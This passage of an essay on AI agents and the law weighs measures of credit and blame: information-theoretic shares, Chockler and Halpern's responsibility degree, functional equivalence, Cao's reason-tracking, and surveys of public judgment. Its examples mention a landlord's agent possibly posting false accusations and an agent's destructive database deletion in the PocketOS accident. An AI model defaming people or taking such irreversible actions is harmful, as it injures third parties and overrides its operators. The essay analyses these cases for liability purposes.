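Assume that the four instructions are equally likely and that the agent is equally likely to take either action an instruction leaves open. Each of the eight actions then has a probability of 1/8. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Eight equally likely actions amount to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, written H(action). Someone who knows the instruction has only two actions left to choose between, which is 1 bit. The instruction has therefore removed 2 bits of uncertainty, written I(instruction; action), and its share is

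I(instruction; action) / H(action) = 2/3.

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, who study how people work with automation, use a similar ratio in their model of human responsibility. Their ratio is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew the machine's contribution, divided by the total uncertainty. In this example the machine contributes only a coin toss between two actions, so their ratio is also 2/3.

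This measure captures something like the control that authorship requires. If the landlord had eight instructions, one for each action, the share would be 1. The share would be 0 if the landlord only ever typed "get the late rent paid", because the instruction would give no information about which action would follow.

The measure is a very poor way to assign blame. The landlord who gives the vague instruction scores 0, so the measure rewards vagueness, as the authorship test does. A landlord could also lower the score by choosing a more erratic agent. If there are 64 equally likely actions and each of four instructions leaves 16 open, the total uncertainty is 6 bits and the instruction still removes only 2, so the score falls to 1/3. The measure also does not account for what the actions are. All four instructions in the table score 2/3, although only "warn other landlords" created a risk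 of a false accusation, with a probability of one in two.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, two computer scientists, proposed a very different measure in 2004. A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice decided the outcome. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the winner scores 1.

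Now suppose the agent has a 1% chance of posting a false accusation whatever the landlord tells it to do. The instruction doesn't make the harm more likely, so by the first kind of measure the landlord contributed nothing to it. But if the landlord could have prevented the post just by switching off access to the message board, nothing else would have had to change, so k is 0 and the landlord scores 1.

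This is much closer to how negligence law works, because it depends on whether someone had a choice that would have avoided the harm. Its weakness is that several parties can each get the maximum score of 1. In the PocketOS accident, Railway could have saved the database by delaying the deletion, and Cursor could have saved it by blocking the command, so each scores 1. Because the scores don't add up to 1, they can't be used as shares of the damages.

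A score of 1 also doesn't depend on what the person knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which averages the score over the situations the person thought possible. If the landlord thought there was a 1 in 200 chance that leaving the board connected would lead to a false post, the degree of blame is 0.005. Such a small number doesn't rule out negligence, because it is only the probability in Learned Hand's formula, and a court would still have to consider the severity of the harm and the burden of preventing it.

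### Treating human and machine contributions alike

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang argue that people and modern AI agents influence each other so much that it is often practically impossible to trace part of a result to one or the other, so they doubt that the human share can be reliably measured. For example, a researcher may keep choosing peer-reviewed articles until the agent learns to prefer them. The agent then raises a topic, the researcher asks more about it, and the final report contains an insight that could plausibly have come from either of them. A log of their messages would not show where the insight came from.

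Mukherjee and Chang propose "functional equivalence". When reasonable record-keeping cannot separate human and machine contributions, they argue, the law should treat the contributions as equivalent and allocate rights and responsibility on other grounds. They do not claim that machines are morally equal to people. In *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), they wrote only that the law "may need to" treat the contributions this way. By January 2026 they had concluded that nothing else would make the law stable.

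In copyright, this means presuming that the person who orchestrated the work is its author. To benefit, an applicant would have to identify that person, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a human reviewed and approved the final version. Clear evidence that the machine worked without meaningful human direction would defeat the claim.

One proposal for harm is to stop tracing the cause and place responsibility on whoever could best control the risk beforehand. This could mean strict liability for developers and for organisations that deploy AI in dangerous fields, with less liability for those that followed good practice. For common, less serious harms, funds would compensate victims regardless of who was at fault, as the American programme for vaccine injuries does.

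This has the advantage that a developer or operator could not escape responsibility by pointing to the agent's complicated history. Suppose a company's AI agent has spent six months adapting to its staff and then sends a customer a false statement. The customer would not have to show whether the statement came from the model's training, the staff's corrections or both.

But the contributions are often easier to separate than they suggest. The landlord typed five words, and the agent wrote three messages that the landlord never read. We can see who did what, but it is harder to decide what follows from it. A negligence claim depends on what precautions people took, so it usually doesn't require a full history of the idea.

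The presumption of authorship is also rather generous. Mukherjee and Chang oppose a new kind of right in AI output because it could flood the market with cheap, legally protected material. Their presumption might have the same effect if applicants could satisfy it by saving their prompts and approving the result. It would also reverse the Copyright Office's position on prompts and approval.

Functional equivalence applies different tests to credit and blame. The landlord could not honestly certify that anyone had reviewed the agent's emails, so the landlord would not qualify for the presumption of authorship. But as the person who deployed the agent, the landlord might still have to pay for the harm. The two rules seem sensible together because reviewing a result is a good reason to give someone credit for it, but failing to review it is a poor reason to excuse them.

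Mukherjee and Chang do suggest that researchers use large collections of logs and information theory to estimate how much of a work the human prompts explain, so that courts have at least statistical evidence. They also mention Shapley values, which divide a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores, these shares add up to the whole. If a false post required both the landlord's connection to the message board and the developer's faulty model, each would get half, but that would not show whether either of them had behaved badly.

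### Authorship through reasons

Another approach keeps a single idea of control but changes what a person has to control. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, adapts the tracking condition, which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Cao observes that artists often do not know exactly what they want when they begin. A painter may see an unexpected result, realise that the picture should be about loneliness, and change everything else to fit. A system that tracked only the painter's original plan would not respond to this new aim.

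Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which has four conditions:

- The creator's reasons can form and change during the work.
- The creator considers those changes and accepts or rejects them, even if only by sensing that something is wrong.
- The changes make a practical difference to how the work develops.
- The creator can reject the system's usual direction and start one that it did not offer.

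There must also be an identifiable person who understands what the AI did and can answer for the main choices.

On this account, the number of prompts does not matter. Jason Allen may have used each of his 624 prompts to move the picture towards a changing idea, or he may have been picking from whatever Midjourney offered. Cao warns that a system trained on a user's past choices can make picking look like pursuing an idea. If the system keeps producing styles the user liked before, the user keeps accepting them, and each acceptance makes the next suggestion more predictable.

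People can invent reasons afterwards, so Cao counts a reason only if the person had it at the time and the work would have gone differently without it. This is a good principle, but an examiner would need earlier versions and rejected images to apply it, and a fluent liar would still have an advantage over an artist who works by instinct. Cao accepts that the account gives no way to measure control and does not decide who owns a copyright.

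Cao's conditions would be much less suitable for assigning blame. A landlord who never considered what the AI agent might post has few reasons for the agent to track, while a careful landlord who revises the instructions every evening meets the conditions much better. If responsibility required this kind of control, the thoughtless landlord would have the stronger excuse. Negligence law works the opposite way, because failing to think about a risk is often what the person did wrong.

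Cao also connects authorship to responsibility by treating an author as someone who can defend the work, correct or withdraw it, and accept the consequences. It seems fair to ask this of anyone who claims credit. If Allen wants to be the author of his picture, he should not call it the machine's work when somebody complains. But people who have never claimed credit for an AI agent's work may still have to answer for it.

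### How people assign credit and blame

In 2023, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that generative AI creates an asymmetry between credit and blame. A person who writes something valuable with a language model may deserve less credit than if they had written it unaided, because they contributed less skill and effort. But if the text is harmful, they may deserve just as much blame, since they could have checked it. Cao thinks this leaves users "losing on both sides".

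The article by Porsdam Mann and colleagues presented an argument but no experiment. Several of them then helped Brian Earp test related questions in a 2024 study in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about someone who had produced helpful or harmful content without AI, with an ordinary language model, or with a model trained on that person's own earlier writing. They generally gave more credit for helpful content produced with the personalised model than with the ordinary one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful content, with a partial exception in China. British participants assigned more blame for harmful content produced with either model than for harmful content produced without AI.

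Paul Formosa and colleagues (2025) reported a result that fits a single test better. They asked 602 people about an author who had received a little, a moderate amount or a lot of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI system. The more help the author had received, the less authorship and responsibility participants attributed to the author. These judgments did not depend on whether the helper was human. But participants attributed more authorship and responsibility to a human helper than to an AI system that had done the same work.

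The two studies do not really conflict. Formosa and colleagues asked about a novel, and nobody in their story was hurt. In that setting, "responsible for the book" may mean little more than "the person who produced it", which would explain why responsibility fell along with authorship. Earp and colleagues asked about blame for harmful content, which is closer to the landlord's case. Their results suggest that people judge credit and blame by different standards when there is harm.

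Other experiments have found that people are reluctant to credit AI. In a 2025 study, Jessica He and colleagues surveyed 155 office and research workers, who consistently gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. In earlier experiments by Fiona Draxler and colleagues, people who had used AI to write postcards often did not feel that they owned the text but still put their own names to it. If operators behave the same way, their claims of authorship will be a poor guide to how much they controlled.

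These studies record what people think about short stories on a screen, and most people have had little reason to think hard about the question. Their opinions do not settle what the law should be. But the asymmetry between credit and blame is easy to defend here. A café owner who heats up a ready-made pie deserves little praise for the recipe, but is fully to blame if a customer falls ill because it was served half-frozen. This is fair to the owner, who could easily have heated the pie properly.

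The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2020, Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that describing an AI system as an agent rather than a tool shifted some credit and responsibility from the artist who used it to the people who developed the technology. According to Cao, this happened even when the artist kept the final choice of pictures. The artist had the same control under either description. If jurors react the same way, it would help the landlord's lawyer to call the software an agent and the tenant's lawyer to call it a tool.
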